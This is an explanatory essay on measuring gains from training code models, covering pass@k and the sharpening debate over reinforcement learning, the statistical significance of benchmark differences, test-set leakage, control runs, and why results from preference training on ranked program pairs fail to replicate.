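Suppose a model solves half of a benchmark's problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@100 is 50%, because 100 attempts at a problem from the first half almost always include a success. If training raises the success rate on the first half to 60%, pass@1 rises to 30% but pass@100 stays at 50%. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve but still can't solve the rest.

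Pass@100 can even fall. If training favours one approach so strongly that the success rate on a problem drops from 2% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts drops from 87% to about 10%.

Most of the evidence on sharpening comes from online reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

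| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Code showed the same pattern. In one block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the untrained model solved 23 at least once. After reinforcement learning it solved 20, including only one that the untrained model had not solved. Reduced variety caused part of the loss, but when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to restore variety, it still fell short of the untrained model. By contrast, a model trained on answers from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model as k grew.

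In a smaller experiment in *What Broke & Why*, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The write-up calls this decisive, but those percentages would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, in which case the drop is a single problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the models' final outputs but not their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

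Other studies found that the lead from training persists as k grows, but they tested only small values of k. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter code model, outperforms the model it was trained from on LiveCodeBench at every k, using 20 samples per problem. Yue and colleagues gave the same two models more attempts, and the original model caught up. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested up to 16 attempts on science questions and reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their lead, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank.

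*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the simple steps within a complex task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so its pass@100 is 9%. If practice on easier tasks raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 35% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but a task it almost always failed is now feasible, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the debate as unresolved.

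Both sides can accept the point in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that reinforcement learning, like training on ranked pairs, can't start from a problem the model never solves.

*Code-Optimise* provides the most direct evidence for pairs of a model's own programs, because Gee and colleagues measured pass@100 as well as pass@1. Both scores are averages over their four models.

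| Training | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 66.6 | 18.5 | 59.4 |
| Imitating all of its own passing programs | 21.9 | 65.4 | 22.6 | 57.7 |
| DPO, passing over failing programs | 24.8 | 72.7 | 26.3 | 62.4 |

Self-imitation looks like sharpening, since the models solved more problems on the first attempt but slightly fewer within 100 attempts. DPO raised both numbers, and raised pass@100 for every model on both benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the models gained new abilities. Gee and colleagues sampled everything at a temperature of 0.6, which is probably too low to show the untrained models at their best over 100 attempts. The untrained models might also have caught up after 1,000 attempts.

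### How much chance can explain

If a model solves a share p of n problems, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 75% pass rate on HumanEval's 164 problems, that is about 3.4 points, which puts the model's true pass rate between about 68% and 82%. This assumes the problems are a random sample of all similar problems that could have been written. If two models each took a separate test of this size, their scores would have to differ by about nine points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

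Both models take the same test, and on most problems they either both succeed or both fail. Only the problems that one model solves and the other fails can show a difference between them. If training had no real effect, each of these would be equally likely to favour either model. In every row below, the trained model solves eight more problems, a gain of 4.9 points.

| Problems solved only after training | Problems solved only before training | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
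|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 4 | 8% |
| 30 | 22 | 33% |

The first row is strong evidence and the last is hardly any. Papers usually publish only total scores, so readers can't run this test, but developers can if they save the result for each problem. Yue and colleagues did publish the result for each problem in their block of LiveCodeBench. Their model lost four problems and gained one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 38% of the time, so that block is weak evidence without their other results.

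Comparing models problem by problem also makes smaller benchmarks useful. If two models disagree on a tenth of the problems, a benchmark needs about 440 problems for a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error. Comparing only the models' overall scores requires about 1,600.

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the score varies between runs. Nechnech and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with KTO three times, and its HumanEval score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, or one problem. The standard error from the choice of problems is larger, about 2.6 points at the same pass rate, and more training runs will not reduce it.

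### Leaked problems and harder tests

A benchmark score means little if the model has seen the solutions. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because they had found more than ten public code repositories with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a source of the APPS tasks. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, so newer models may well have seen its solutions too.

Leaks can distort results even when the training pairs contain no test problems. Suppose the original model's training data included a benchmark solution, which the model now reproduces in one attempt out of five. If training on ranked pairs makes the model more consistent in general, it may reproduce that solution more often, and the score will rise even though the model is only reproducing a memorized answer.

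For *CodeDPO*, Zhang and colleagues checked the training data for text similar to HumanEval. The average similarity was 0.109, close to the 0.105 of another widely used dataset, and their filter removed fewer than 30 examples. A low average doesn't rule out a few near-copies, and the check doesn't cover the data the models were trained on earlier.

Splitting the problems by date is safer. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) trains on 880 LiveCodeBench problems published up to January 4, 2025, and tests on the 175 added later. This keeps the test problems out of the training set, but the original model may already have seen them unless its training data ended before they appeared. The split also leaves a small test set, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points at a 30% pass rate.

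Easy benchmarks can miss serious damage as well as real gains. When Nechnech and colleagues gave failing programs 2.5 times as much weight in the whole-program part of STEP-KTODER's loss, the model's score on HumanEval, an easy benchmark, stayed at 87.8%, but its score on the harder LiveCodeBench fell from 12.7% to 4.9%.

### Control runs

A control run repeats the experiment with one ingredient removed or changed. Four are particularly useful for ranked pairs.

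| Control run | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Imitate the same chosen programs | The good programs alone produced the gain |
| Pair the programs at random | Any training on these programs would have helped |
| Swap the chosen and rejected programs | The order within each pair doesn't matter |
| Spend the same computing power on more samples at use | The untrained model would do as well with more attempts |

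As earlier sections described, random pairs made the *CodeDPO* models much worse, and reversed pairs lowered the average score in the delta learning experiments, so the order within each pair mattered in both cases.

The fourth control is demanding when tests are available at use, because the developer can then draw many programs and keep one that passes. In *Code-Optimise*, the untrained models solved an average of 44.7% of HumanEval within ten attempts, while the models trained with DPO solved 24.8% on the first. But ten attempts take ten times as much computation on every request, whereas training is done only once. Sampling the training data took 38,400 programs per model, and a developer who drew one extra program per request would reach that number after 38,400 requests.

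Tests are often unavailable when a model is in use, for example when it completes code as a programmer types, but extra samples can still help. Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem from Codex-S, an early code model from OpenAI, and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This solved 44.5% of HumanEval problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% when they used the tests to choose. A small gain from training on pairs should also be compared with the gain from this kind of selection.

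### Whether the rejected programs matter

Self-imitation is the most informative control because it keeps the good programs and drops the bad ones. In *PLUM*, Zhang and colleagues ran it with the same passing programs they used for KTO. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and their more thorough versions.

| Model | Before training | Self-imitation | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
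| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| MagiCoder-DS | 66.1 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| MagiCoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 70.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-DS | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter-CL | 64.9 | 58.2 | 64.7 | 65.9 |

(The paper prints 77.4 as DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct's average with DPO, but its four scores average 74.9.)

KTO and DPO both beat self-imitation on all six models, KTO by 0.7 to 7.7 points. Self-imitation improved only two of the models. This is good evidence that the failing programs helped. The model being trained wrote every program, so a stronger model's code can't explain the difference. GPT-4 wrote the tests, but all three methods relied on them equally.

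Using failures in training isn't enough by itself to improve a model. When Zhang and colleagues marked programs as good or bad with a special token instead of using a ranking loss, five of the six models got worse.

Some of the difference may have another cause. KTO and DPO measure changes against the frozen copy, but self-imitation does not, so it may have pulled the models too far from their starting point, especially OpenCodeInterpreter-CL, which lost 6.7 points. Running KTO on the passing programs alone, or self-imitation with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy, would separate the two causes.

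*CodeDPO* includes a similar comparison, but DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote the programs, so imitation here means copying a stronger model. The table gives HumanEval scores.

| Training | DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | DeepSeekCoder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Imitating the best programs | 39.0 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| KTO | 40.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 42.1 | 57.3 | 59.8 |

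Imitation accounts for 70% to 80% of the total gain on HumanEval. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, DPO solved five more problems than imitation. Even if DPO solved every problem that imitation did plus five more, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. With the other two models, DPO solved three and six more problems than imitation, and KTO did worse than imitation on both.

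DPO also led by about two points on MBPP for all three models, so its advantage is probably real, though much smaller than the difference between the first and last rows suggests. When a stronger model writes the programs, most of the benefit may come from its good code. Failures seem to matter more when the model trains on its own programs, perhaps because it learns little from copying its own successes.

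### Why a gain may not carry over

In *Code-Optimise*, training on pairs of passing and failing programs raised four models' pass@1 by an average of 7.8 points on MBPP and 4.3 on HumanEval. When Zhang and colleagues reran the method on eight other models, MBPP scores rose by only 1.7 points on average, and HumanEval scores fell by 1.1.

The two teams measured success differently, which could explain much of the difference in their results. Gee and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem at a temperature of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so writes one fixed program per problem. If a model writes a correct program 40% of the time and each of two faulty ones 30% of the time, and training raises the 40% to 60%, the sampled pass rate rises by 20 percentage points. Greedy decoding would probably produce the correct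 program both before and after training, so its score wouldn't change. A method that mostly makes a model's most likely programs even more likely can therefore look much better under sampling than under greedy decoding.

The starting models differed too. Gee and colleagues used models with no instruction training, whereas four of the eight in the rerun had already learned from large sets of coding instructions and had less room to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, because StarCoder2-7B had no such training and still lost three points on HumanEval.

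The small number of training tasks, all from MBPP, probably matters as well. In *CodeDPO*, the 1.3-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 points on HumanEval and lost 2.3 on MBPP when trained on a quarter of the pairs (about 28,000), but it improved on both when trained on all of them.

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the rerun isn't a neutral test. Many of the changes in score are also small. Two of the models fell by 2.4 points on HumanEval, a difference of four problems.

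A single experiment can also produce gains on some kinds of task but not others. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science tasks that use seven software libraries, *CodeDPO* raised the average score of all eight models. But on the 45 tasks for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, all eight solved one to five fewer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their training data contained few TensorFlow examples. A developer whose users depend on a particular library should therefore test on it separately, with the sampling settings those users will have.
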